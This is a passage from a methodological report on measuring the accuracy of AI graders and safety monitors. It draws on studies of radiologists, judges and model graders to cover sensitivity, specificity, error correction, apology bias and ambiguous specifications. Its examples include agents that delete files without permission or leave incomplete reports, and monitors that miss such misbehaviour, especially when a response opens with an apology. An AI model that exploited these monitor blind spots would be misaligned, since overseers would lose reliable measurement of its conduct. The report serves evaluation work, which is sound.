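| Skilled, medium | 6.7% | 69% | 12.9% |
| Skilled, strict | 15.9% | 84% | 22.7% |
| Less skilled, lenient | 2.3% | 16% | 3.6% |
| Less skilled, medium | 10.0% | 39% | 12.9% |
| Less skilled, strict | 30.9% | 69% | 34.7% |

Suppose we plot the share of misbehaviour a grader flags against the share of acceptable transcripts they flag. Each level of skill gives one curve, called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A grader who becomes stricter moves up and to the right along the same curve, catching more misbehaviour but also flagging more acceptable transcripts. A grader who becomes more skilled moves to a higher curve. A grader who flagged at random would be on the diagonal, flagging the same share of misbehaviour as of acceptable transcripts.

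Both medium graders flag 12.9% of transcripts, so comparing flag rates would not distinguish them. Out of 100 transcripts with misbehaviour, the more skilled grader catches 69 and the less skilled one catches 39. The less skilled grader can also catch 69, but only by flagging almost a third of the acceptable transcripts.

### Radiologists who diagnosed more and missed more

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) separated thresholds from skill among radiologists looking for pneumonia. They used chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. After exclusions, they had 4,663,840 X-rays, taken between 1999 and 2015 and read by 3,199 radiologists.

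An X-ray usually went to whichever radiologist was on call. Chan and colleagues therefore compared radiologists only after allowing for the hospital station, hour of day, day of the week and month. They then checked 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. These characteristics strongly predicted whether a patient would get a diagnosis, but did little to predict whether the assigned radiologist diagnosed often or rarely. A small imbalance remained in the full set of 104 stations. It was negligible in 44 stations that they had selected because patients' ages were balanced across radiologists, and the main result was stronger there.

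The researchers couldn't check positive diagnoses, because a patient who recovers on antibiotics may or may not have had pneumonia. They could see many of the missed cases, since untreated pneumonia tends to get worse. They counted a case as missed when a patient left without a diagnosis and then received one between 12 hours and 10 days after the X-ray.

A radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates would diagnose pneumonia in 8.9% of patients, and one at the 90th percentile in 12.3%. Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more cases also missed more. If the radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer cases, or at worst the same number, because each extra diagnosis either catches a case or is a false alarm. The pattern violates monotonicity so badly that using radiologists as an instrument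 would imply that diagnosing pneumonia makes patients more likely to return with it untreated.

The explanation depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The researchers estimate that the average radiologist treats a miss as 6.71 times as bad. Such a radiologist should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds 1 / (1 + 6.71), or 13%.

Imagine two radiologists who both follow that rule and each see 100 patients, ten of whom have pneumonia. The skilled radiologist finds ten X-rays suspicious, and eight of them show pneumonia. Each of those patients has an 80% chance of having it, so this radiologist diagnoses all ten and misses two cases. The less skilled radiologist finds 30 X-rays suspicious, and only six of them show pneumonia. The chance is now 20%, which is still above 13%, so this radiologist diagnoses all 30 and misses four cases. The less skilled radiologist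 diagnoses three times as many patients and misses twice as many cases, with the same values. In *Missed diagnoses*, an account of the research from the Stanford institute SIEPR, Gentzkow says that doctors who struggle will diagnose many patients "because they just aren't sure".

Chan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate how much skill mattered overall. They simulated what would happen if every radiologist had average skill but still weighed missed diagnoses against false alarms in their own way. Diagnosis rates would vary 39% less and miss rates 78% less. Making all radiologists weigh the two errors the same way, without changing their skill, would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and have no significant effect on misses. The percentages come from separate simulations, so they needn't add up to 100.

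The finding that high diagnosers missed more cases is firmer than these shares, which depend on the model's assumption of bell curves. Some patients developed pneumonia after the X-ray, and the model allows for this. Others may have gone to a different health service when they got worse, but the results were similar when the researchers kept only patients who relied heavily on the veterans' hospitals.

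The study implies that making graders more consistent can make results worse when they differ in skill. Suppose the hospital told the less skilled radiologist to match the skilled one and diagnose only ten patients. The less skilled radiologist would choose ten of the 30 suspicious X-rays more or less at random, catching about two cases and missing eight, instead of missing four. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single diagnostic cut-off for all radiologists would reduce false alarms but add enough misses to do more harm than good. Combining the readings of two radiologists would close as much as 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis, if their errors were independent.

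Nobody appears to have repeated this analysis with AI graders, which may not set their thresholds by weighing the consequences of errors in this way. But the arithmetic is the same, so forcing a weak grader to flag as often as a strong one won't make it equally accurate, and could make it less accurate than it was.

### Using a second judge to check the first

Courts rarely find out which decisions were right. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, got around this by using one judge's decisions to check another's. In Canada, people whose claims for refugee status have failed can apply to the Federal Court. A judge first decides whether the claimant has an arguable case. If so, the case goes to a full hearing, often before a different judge. The court assigns judges more or less at random at both stages.

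Suppose first-stage judges A and B each approve 150 of 1,000 claimants, and second-stage judges then find in favour of 90 of the claimants A approved and 60 of those B approved. A and B are equally lenient, but A is better at picking claimants whom other judges will also approve. Norris calls this consistency. Measuring it requires only that the second judge decides independently and uses similar criteria, so nobody needs to know the right answer.

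Norris estimates that two judges who approve the same share of claimants would still disagree about 13% of all claimants. For the average judge, an equally severe colleague would reject 58% of the claimants that judge had approved. The first stage therefore turns away many people who would have won at the second. If every claimant had a full hearing, an estimated 19.4% would succeed, compared with 6% under the actual system. The 19.4% is an extrapolation from a statistical model, because claimants who failed at the first stage never had a full hearing.

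Judges became more consistent with experience, especially in their first year, and the estimates correlated with refugee lawyers' opinions of the judges. But judges could agree with each other and still be inaccurate, for example if they all undervalued the same kind of evidence.

Evaluators could use the same method when senior reviewers reread every flagged transcript. Among first graders with equal flag rates, the reviewers agree most with the one whose flags they confirm most often. For a fair comparison, evaluators should assign reviewers at random and hide from them who made each flag.

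### Correcting a flag rate

An evaluator can measure a grader's accuracy more directly with planted cases, which are transcripts made or chosen so that the evaluator knows the right verdict in advance. For example, the evaluator might insert a step into an ordinary agent run in which the agent deletes files it was told to keep. The share of planted misbehaviour that a grader flags estimates its sensitivity, and the share of planted acceptable behaviour that it passes estimates its specificity.

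With these two figures, an evaluator can work back from the flag rate to the true rate. Flags come either from misbehaviour that the grader caught or from acceptable behaviour that it wrongly flagged:

flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Rearranging gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to model graders, using human-labelled transcripts to estimate their sensitivity and specificity.

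If a grader has a flag rate of 12%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the true rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 8.2%. If its specificity is 90%, the true rate is (0.12 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 2.5%. At a specificity of 85%, the formula gives −4%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 90% to 80%, with specificity at 95%, raises the estimate only from 8.2% to 9.3%. Specificity matters more because most transcripts are acceptable, so a small change in how often the grader wrongly flags them changes the flag rate a lot.

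The evaluator therefore needs many acceptable planted cases. If a grader wrongly flags 10 out of 200, its estimated specificity is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 98%. Across that interval, the corrected estimate of the true rate ranges from 4.9% to 11.4%, even if the evaluator knows the flag rate and sensitivity exactly. With 2,000 acceptable cases and the same error rate, the range for the true rate narrows to about 7% to 9%.

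Measuring rare misbehaviour requires a grader with a very low false-positive rate. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's 54,218 Codex transcripts at severity 3 or above. A monitor with a specificity of 99.937% would produce about that many flags on average even if none of the transcripts contained severe misbehaviour. To show with 95% confidence that a grader's specificity is higher than this, an evaluator would have to give it about 4,800 acceptable transcripts and get no false flags. Having people reread the 34 flagged transcripts would be much easier and would identify the false flags, but it wouldn't find any severe misbehaviour the monitor missed.

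The formula also becomes unstable when graders are weak. Its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags misbehaviour and acceptable behaviour at the same rate. If J is 0.2, the formula multiplies any sampling error in the flag rate by five. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found in simulations that a method called PPI++ worked better with weak graders.

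In PPI++, experts label a random sample of the transcripts from the model under test. Suppose they find misbehaviour in 8% of 500 transcripts. The grader flags 13% of those 500 but only 12% of all 10,000, which suggests that the sample contains slightly more misbehaviour than the rest. PPI++ therefore lowers the experts' figure by a fraction of that one-point difference. The fraction depends on how strongly the grader's verdicts correlate with the experts'. If it is 0.6, the estimate is 7.4%. If the grader's verdicts are unrelated to the experts', the fraction is close to zero and the estimate stays close to 8%.

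### Errors that shrink or reverse a difference

A grader's errors also affect comparisons between two AI models. If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for both, subtracting one flag rate from the other gives

difference in flag rates = J × difference in true rates.

Suppose two models misbehave on 20% and 10% of tasks, and a grader has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. J is 0.8, and the flag rates are 26% and 18%, so the true difference of 10 points shrinks to 8, though the models are still ranked correctly. If the models instead misbehave on 2% and 1% of tasks, the flag rates are 11.6% and 10.8%. The second model misbehaves half as often as the first, but its flag rate is only 7% lower.

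Grader errors are more dangerous when their rates differ between models. Suppose two models both misbehave on 10% of tasks and the grader's sensitivity is 90% for both, but its specificity is 95% for the first model and 90% for the second, perhaps because the second writes in an unfamiliar style. The flag rates are 13.5% and 18%, and the 4.5-point difference comes entirely from false positives. If the second model misbehaves on only 8% of tasks, its flag rate is still 16.4%, so the safer model looks worse. This is a grader-by-model interaction, so using the same grader for both models doesn't remove it.

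Fiedler found errors like these in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and two other models graded the answers as right or wrong. The table shows Youden's J for each grader on each model's answers.

| Subject and grader | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
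| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both graders were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones, and Mistral Large did so little better than chance that its J could have been zero. Correcting both models' biology scores with error rates measured on only one of them ranked the models in the wrong order with high confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, a correction shared between models could even make the scores less accurate.

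The graders in this study checked answers to exam questions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to safety evaluations. Evaluators should still measure a grader's sensitivity and specificity separately on each model they want to compare, at least until they have shown that the grader's error rates are about the same across models.

### Editing a transcript without changing the right verdict

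A planted case can show that a grader makes mistakes, but not always why. To find a cause, an evaluator can change one feature of a transcript that shouldn't affect the verdict and have the transcript graded again.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) did this in *Safer or Luckier?* with 11 model graders from five families. The study started with 2,303 pairs of responses to safety-related prompts, on topics such as misinformation and self-harm. The graders had to say which response in a pair was safer, or declare a tie. The researchers then edited the responses by adding an opening apology, a made-up source or a closing offer of further help, or by rewording them at greater length. They also swapped the order of the two responses.

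In one test, a grader compared a response with an edited copy of itself, so the right answer was always a tie. In a more realistic test, the grader compared responses from two different AI models. The researchers edited all of one model's responses and measured how much the edit changed that model's win rate. The table gives the results for seven of the graders, in percentage points. For the apology, a positive number means the grader favoured it. For order, a positive number means the grader favoured whichever response came first.

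| Grader | Apology, response against its own copy | Apology, responses from two models | Order, responses from two models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −16 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −12 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

The paper's finding that an apology can shift preferences by up to 98% comes from comparing a response with its own copy. The apology is then the only difference, so even a slight preference can decide every verdict. When the responses differed in other ways, the apology moved win rates by at most 15 points. That is still a large effect, and it is the better guide to how much a published comparison might change. The order of the responses had a greater effect in this test, but evaluators can cancel that out by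 presenting each pair in both orders. Swapping the order doesn't remove the effect of apologies that a model writes itself.

The graders matched the majority of three human annotators on between 62% and 71% of pairs, but those with higher agreement weren't more resistant to the edits. If most of the safe responses in a test set contain apologies, a grader can score well just by checking for them.

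Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried panels that decided by majority vote. The best panel had three models, chosen partly because their biases pointed in opposite directions. It was more robust than most single graders, but apologies and order still affected it. The researchers picked its members using results from the same tests, so it might do worse on new ones. All 11 graders are now more than two years old, and newer models may react differently.

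These graders chose between two responses instead of flagging one, but the same bias could distort flag rates. Suppose a grader's specificity is 95%, and it catches 90% of misbehaviour in ordinary responses but only 70% when the response opens with an apology. If two models both misbehave on 10% of tasks, the flag rate will be 11.5% for a model that always opens with an apology and 13.5% for one that never does. The model that apologises looks safer because the grader misses more of its misbehaviour.

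To test for this, an evaluator could add an apology to several hundred transcripts and count how many verdicts change. Some verdicts would change even without the apology. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated their comparisons without any edits, between 0% and 5.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the grader, even though they had turned off random word choice. The evaluator should therefore also grade the unedited transcripts twice and subtract the number of verdicts that differ between those two runs.

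Someone also has to judge whether the edit is irrelevant. The apology in this study said that the chatbot couldn't respond, and the full response followed. Such an apology doesn't seem to make the content safer, but a reader might reasonably treat a sincere warning differently. In the server example from the start of the report, adding a sentence in which the agent tells the user about the archive would probably change the correct verdict, so that edit couldn't be used to test for bias.

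### Graders that pass nearly everything

A grader can have high overall accuracy but very low sensitivity when misbehaviour is rare. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme example from outside safety research. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school pupils, and the same 14 models then graded the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts also graded all the feedback from six of the models.

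Most of the graders recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, the team's own summary, describes such graders as "essentially rubber-stamping everything". If invalid feedback stands in for misbehaviour, their specificity was above 96% and their sensitivity below 25%. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a grader with exactly 96% specificity and 25% sensitivity would be right 91% of the time, while a grader that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

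Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest figure of the 14 graders. It could have been more skilled than the others, or only stricter. With the bell curves from the start of this section, its two averages would be 1.07 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.08 for a grader that caught 25% of the invalid feedback and recognised 96% of the valid feedback. On that measure, the two are about equally skilled, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a stricter threshold. The comparison is rough, because 25% and 96% are only approximate limits for the other graders.

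A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because most of the graders missed the same errors. Jain and colleagues instead rejected an item whenever at least four of the 14 graders marked it invalid, which caught 30.9% while still passing 95.5% of the valid feedback. This reduced the largest error in any model's estimated share of valid feedback to 2.8 percentage points, from 4.8 with a majority vote on the same cleaned-up data. Estimating each grader's error rates from human labels and correcting for them reduced it further, to 1.2 points. Both methods needed human labels, since the team also used them to choose the cut-off of four. The correction assumes that a grader makes the same errors whichever model it is grading. That assumption worked here but failed for Fiedler's biology questions.

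Graders can also lose accuracy when they judge responses that look different from those they were validated on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four specialised safety graders on responses that people had labelled as harmful or harmless, in a set balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. On average, the graders did only slightly better than guessing. One grader judged 45% of one model's responses correctly and 58% of another's, although the requests were of the same kind.

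Changing the thresholds wouldn't have fixed this. The area under a grader's ROC curve is 1 if the grader separates harmful from harmless responses perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. One grader's area ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the kind of response. The graders were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

The study found near-chance accuracy on difficult cases, which doesn't show that these graders do as badly on everything. People labelled only responses that another automated grader had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that any grader would get right. The difficult cases still matter a great deal for a published rate, because most false flags come from them.

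### Are planted cases like real ones?

The correction works only if graders make the same errors on planted cases as on real transcripts. Planted misbehaviour may be easier to spot, because someone writing a transcript with an unauthorised deletion is likely to make the deletion obvious, whereas a real agent's deletion may be one of hundreds of otherwise routine steps. Suppose a grader catches 90% of planted misbehaviour but only 60% of the real kind. With a flag rate of 12% and a specificity of 95%, the evaluator would report a corrected rate of 8.2%, when the true rate is 12.7%.

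Acceptable planted cases can also be too easy, which causes the opposite error. If they are all dull and harmless, the grader may pass 98% of them but only 92% of real acceptable transcripts, because some of the real ones look suspicious. The evaluator would then report a rate of 11.4% when the true rate is 4.9%.

A grader's measured sensitivity also depends on the topics of the planted cases. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model graders are better at identifying explicit harms such as violence than at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A set of planted cases made up mostly of violent content would therefore overstate a grader's sensitivity to bad financial advice.

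Planted cases can also be stranger than real ones. A model-written transcript may contain phrases or file names that no real user would produce, and a grader could react to those instead of the behaviour. Evaluators can reduce this risk by starting from real transcripts and changing as little as possible. For instance, they can make acceptable and misbehaving versions of the same run by changing only whether the user had permitted the deletion. They can then check whether a separate model can tell the edited transcripts from untouched ones.

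A random sample of real transcripts with expert labels avoids the problem, but requires many labels when misbehaviour is rare. At a true rate of 1%, experts would have to read 10,000 transcripts to find about 100 cases. As a compromise, evaluators can measure specificity on real transcripts, where acceptable cases are plentiful, and sensitivity on planted cases of misbehaviour. They should then report how the corrected rate would change if real misbehaviour were harder to spot than the planted cases.

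### Errors in the expert labels

Expert labels also have grader effects. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, tested whether model graders could assess chatbot replies to people showing signs of psychosis. They wrote 16 messages based on published clinical cases and collected replies from four models. Two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies, such as whether it validated a delusion. When they disagreed, they discussed the reply and settled on one answer, which became the standard for the model graders.

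The human raters' agreement before discussion, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The three model graders' agreement with the final answers ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 and varied widely by question. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed perfectly on whether a reply had failed to suggest professional help, while the lowest kappa was 0.34, for Kimi K2 on one question. Clinicians had helped to write the questions, but neither rater had clinical training. Two psychiatrists might have settled some of the disputed replies differently, which would have raised or lowered the model graders' kappas.

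Gemini's 0.75 also can't be compared directly with the human 0.80, because the 0.80 compares one person with another, while the 0.75 compares the model with an answer that both people had agreed on. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) propose a fairer comparison for software engineering research. They set one person's labels aside and measure how well that person and the model grader each agree with the remaining people. They do this separately for items on which people mostly agree and items on which they don't, since some disputed items may have no single right verdict.

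Even a few errors by experts can make a grader seem less accurate than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour, and an expert has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. The expert correctly flags 95 transcripts and wrongly flags 45, for a total of 140. A perfect grader would flag only 95 of those 140, so its sensitivity measured against the expert's labels would be 68%. Its measured specificity would be 99.4%.

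With those figures, the correction changes the perfect grader's flag rate from 10%, which was right, to 14%, the expert's own flag rate. The correction therefore estimates what this expert would have flagged, including the expert's mistakes and leniency. If several experts independently labelled some of the same transcripts, evaluators could see how much the corrected rate depends on the choice of expert.

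## Ambiguous rules or mistaken graders

Calculating sensitivity and specificity requires each transcript to have one right verdict. An ambiguous specification may not determine one, as with the agent that archived and deleted a colleague's folder.

Legal scholars have argued for most of a century about how often judges face cases in which the law doesn't require a single outcome. *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman 2014) showed that court records can narrow the possibilities even if nobody agrees on what the law requires. Fischman defines three quantities. Inconsistency is the chance that two randomly chosen judges would decide a randomly chosen case differently. Indeterminacy, which for graders is specification ambiguity, is the share of cases without a single required outcome. Error is the share of decisions that conflict with an outcome the law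 requires, so a judge can't err in an indeterminate case.

A panel of judges can become less consistent and more accurate at the same time. Suppose two judges always agree and are always wrong. If a third judge who is always right joins them, two of the three pairs disagree about every case, so inconsistency rises from 0% to 67%, while the error rate falls from 100% to 67%.

### What flag rates reveal about disagreement

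With one decision per case, two judges' rates only limit how often they would have disagreed, as in the earlier example of graders who flag 25% and 15%. To find the limits for any two rates, suppose two graders flag shares a and b of comparable transcripts, and there is a share x that both would flag. The first grader alone would flag a − x and the second alone b − x, so they would disagree on a + b − 2x. The overlap x can't exceed the smaller of the two rates. It also can't be below zero, or below a + b − 1 if the rates add up to more than 100%. Therefore

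|a − b| ≤ disagreement ≤ min(a + b, 2 − a − b).

Disagreement is at the lower limit if monotonicity holds.

The range of possible disagreement rates can be very wide. In the US Supreme Court's 2000–2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Those figures are consistent with the two disagreeing in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. Because the justices vote on the same cases, Fischman could measure the actual rate, which was 41%.

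Dividing the cases by type can narrow the range of possible disagreement and never widens it. Suppose two graders each flag 20% of a set that is half deletions and half incomplete reports. Based on those overall rates alone, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 40% of the cases. But if one flags 30% of the deletions and 10% of the reports, and the other flags 10% of the deletions and 30% of the reports, they must disagree on at least 20% of each type, and therefore at least 20% of the whole set.

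For larger courts, Fischman averages over all pairs of judges. In an invented example, seven judges decide in favour of the claimant in 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of cases. The difference between two judges' rates averages 21 percentage points across the 21 pairs, so the average disagreement rate is at least 21%. Disagreement is highest when the favourable votes are spread as evenly as possible over the cases. The seven rates add up to 230%, so 70% of cases would get two favourable votes and 30% would get three. A 2–5 vote puts 10 of the 21 pairs in disagreement and a 3–4 vote puts 12, which makes the maximum average disagreement rate 50.5%.

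An even spread may be more plausible than it sounds. Judges presumably agree about which cases are strong, but people tend to settle clear-cut disputes before a judge hears them, and judges may have no common ranking of the rest. The same could happen if an evaluator has a cheap model remove the obvious transcripts and sends only the doubtful ones to the graders.

### Trading ambiguity against error

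The rates at which judges grant claims also constrain the possible combinations of error and indeterminacy. Suppose the law requires a decision for the claimant in a share q of cases and leaves a share u open. A judge who never errs then grants between q and q + u of the cases. A judge with a lower rate r has wrongly refused at least q − r of the cases, and a judge with a higher rate has wrongly granted at least r − q − u. Fischman averages these minimum errors over the judges, then finds the value of q that minimizes the average.

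If every case has one right outcome, u is zero and the best value of q is the median judge's rate, 30%. The seven judges' rates are 20, 10, 5, 0, 5, 20 and 30 points away from it, so at least 12.9% of their decisions are wrong. If no judge ever errs, the range from q to q + u has to include both the 10% judge and the 60% judge, so at least 50% of the cases are indeterminate. The formula also gives the combinations in between:

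| Indeterminate cases | Lowest possible error |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0% |

Fischman plots these combinations as a curve. Points below the curve are incompatible with the judges' rates, and points on or just above it are possible. The rates don't show which possible point is correct, so two people with opposite theories of law can accept the same curve and still disagree about where the court lies on it.

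Fischman then drew the curve for asylum claims in New York's immigration court, which assigns most cases to judges at random. To keep the judges' caseloads similar, Fischman included only claims by Chinese applicants in 2003 and excluded those first raised during deportation proceedings. That left 2,593 cases. Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, grant rates ranged from 2% to 89% and were spread fairly evenly across that range.

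Two randomly chosen judges would disagree on between 28.8% and 51.7% of these claims. If every claim had one right outcome, the judges decided at least 20% of them wrongly. If a fifth of the claims had no single right outcome, at least 10% of the decisions were wrong. Every decision could have been correct only if at least 84% of the claims had no single right outcome. These figures come from a conference draft, in which Fischman warned that the method for estimating sampling uncertainty needed correcting but expected the results to change little.

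It is hard to believe that the law settled only 16% of the claims, so some of the judges were probably making mistakes. It is much less clear how many were, partly because the judges also had to decide whether they believed an applicant's story. "Indeterminate" here includes cases where the evidence, not the law, allowed two answers.

Fischman counted abandoned and withdrawn claims as denials. Applicants were more likely to give up if they were assigned a strict judge, so dropping those claims would have biased the comparison. An evaluator who discards every transcript that a model grader refuses to grade could introduce a similar bias.

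Errors and ambiguity also need different remedies. Better training or closer review should reduce errors, but where the law leaves the choice open, a reviewer can only replace one judge's discretion with another's. Similarly, a more capable grader can't find the right verdict if the specification doesn't determine one.

### Three graders and OpenAI's specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, collected verdicts that allow the same analysis for AI graders. They were looking for faults in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. From a list of 3,307 values that Claude models expressed in real conversations, they drew 150,000 random pairs and had three models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling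 the board that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers also made versions that leaned towards one value or the other, which gave them more than 410,000 scenarios.

Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. A model then scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The researchers measured how much the answers differed by the standard deviation of these scores, using whichever value gave the larger figure. They suspected that answers would differ most where the specification was unclear.

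To check, they gave three graders, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the whole specification and answers from five OpenAI models. A grader could call an answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the researchers counted the last two as flags. They define frequent non-compliance as all five models' answers to a scenario being flagged. By majority vote of the graders, this happened in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Within the second group, the rate rose with the level of disagreement, from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end.

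Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of faults in the specification, because if five different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could comply. They found requests where helping seemed to violate a safety rule and refusing seemed to violate the instruction to assume best intentions. But the requests that produce the most varied answers may also be the ones that models handle worst or that graders are quickest to flag. A contradiction in the rules also needn't make graders disagree, because careful graders may all flag every answer if each possible answer breaks some rule.

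Disagreements between graders are more useful for separating ambiguous rules from grader errors. On 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%.

| Pair of graders | Gap between flag rates | Answers they disagreed on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 12.6 points | 32.48% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6 points | 27.61% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 point | 23.16% |

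o3 and Gemini flagged almost the same share of answers but disagreed about nearly a quarter of them. If the three graders had differed only in leniency, an average pair would have disagreed on 8.4% of the answers, but the actual figure is 27.8%. The remainder is pattern disagreement and repeat noise.

### Applying the curve to the graders

Zhang and colleagues didn't draw Fischman's curve. The calculations below use their published percentages but are not their own. The three graders' flag rates have a median of 36.5% and differ from it by 11.6, 1.0 and 0 percentage points. These rates alone imply at least 4.2% error if every answer has one right verdict, or at least 12.6% ambiguity if no grader erred.

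The disagreements between pairs allow a stronger conclusion, as long as they refer to flags and passes. If the researchers had instead compared all three verdicts, "ambiguous" against "non-compliant" would count as a disagreement even though both are flags. The reported Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, settles the matter. The average pair agreed on 72.3% of the answers. The average flag rate was 40.0%, so two verdicts picked at random from the whole set would match 0.40² + 0.60² = 52% of the time. Kappa is then

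(72.3 − 52) / (100 − 52) = 0.42,

which is the figure Zhang and colleagues report. With three classes, kappa would round to 0.42 only if fewer than about 0.3% of the verdicts were "ambiguous", and then the distinction would hardly matter.

With two classes, three graders either agree or split two against one. Each split makes two of the three pairs disagree, so the share of answers with split verdicts is

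(32.48 + 27.61 + 23.16) / 2 = 41.6%.

If the specification requires one verdict on every answer, at least one of the three graders is wrong about each of the 41.6% of answers on which they disagree, so at least 41.6 / 3 = 13.9% of all verdicts are errors. If no grader erred, the specification allows more than one verdict on at least 41.6% of the answers.

| Answers the specification leaves open | Lowest error, from flag rates alone | Lowest error, from verdicts on the same answers |
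| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4.2% | 13.9% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 0% | 7.2% |
| 30% | 0% | 3.9% |
| 41.6% | 0% | 0% |

The lower bound on error or ambiguity therefore more than triples when every grader reads the same answers. These percentages would probably be lower for ordinary transcripts, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult.

They are also minimums, because graders who agree can all be wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) explains that two graders who always agree could be always right, always wrong or anything in between. If they disagree, they can't both be perfect. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this asymmetry to monitor graders when nobody knows the right answers. Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 disagreed on 32.5% of the answers, so if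 each answer has one right verdict, at least one of them was wrong on 16.2% or more. A company that required 85% accuracy from each grader would know that at least one had failed, but not which one.

Without further assumptions, the graders' average error could be as high as 86%, which would happen if they were wrong about every unanimous verdict and the minority was right about every split. Assuming that unanimous verdicts are correct lowers the maximum to 27.8%. Fischman considers a similar assumption for courts, because a view shared by nearly all judges may simply be what the law is. The assumption is riskier for model graders because they can make the same mistakes. In the feedback on pupils' Python programs, most of the 14 graders missed the same faults.

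### The effect of the voting rule

When graders split this often, the rule for combining their verdicts has a large effect. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most, the same answers and verdicts gave a frequent non-compliance rate of 9.7% by majority vote and 49.4% when a single grader's flag was enough to count against an answer.

Requiring flags on all five answers magnifies the difference. If the flags were independent, raising the share of flagged answers from 63% to 87% would raise the share of scenarios with five flags from about 10% to about 50%. Real flags aren't independent, because all five answers respond to the same request, but a moderate change in the share of flagged answers can still produce a fivefold change in the headline figure.

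For single answers, the flag rates and pairwise disagreements give a range for the result under each rule. Of the 5,000 answers, all three graders flagged between 16% and 24%, at least two flagged between 30% and 46%, and at least one flagged between 58% and 66%. A developer could get a rate near 20% or near 60% by choosing a different rule, without changing any verdict. Which rule makes sense depends on why the graders disagreed.

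### One right verdict, observed with noise

On one view, every transcript has a true label and graders sometimes get it wrong. In the standard model of this view, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, each grader has a fixed sensitivity and specificity, and the graders' errors are independent once the true label is given. A computer can start from the majority verdicts and estimate each grader's accuracy against them. It then uses those accuracies to recalculate how likely each label is, giving more weight to better graders, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

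There are good reasons to take this view in safety evaluations. A company writes its specification for a purpose and can usually say what it meant. Many disagreements also come from oversights rather than different readings of the rules. For example, a grader may not notice that an agent deleted a backup at step 180 of a 400-step run. Calling every disagreement ambiguous would excuse careless grading and discourage anyone from finding out which grader was right.

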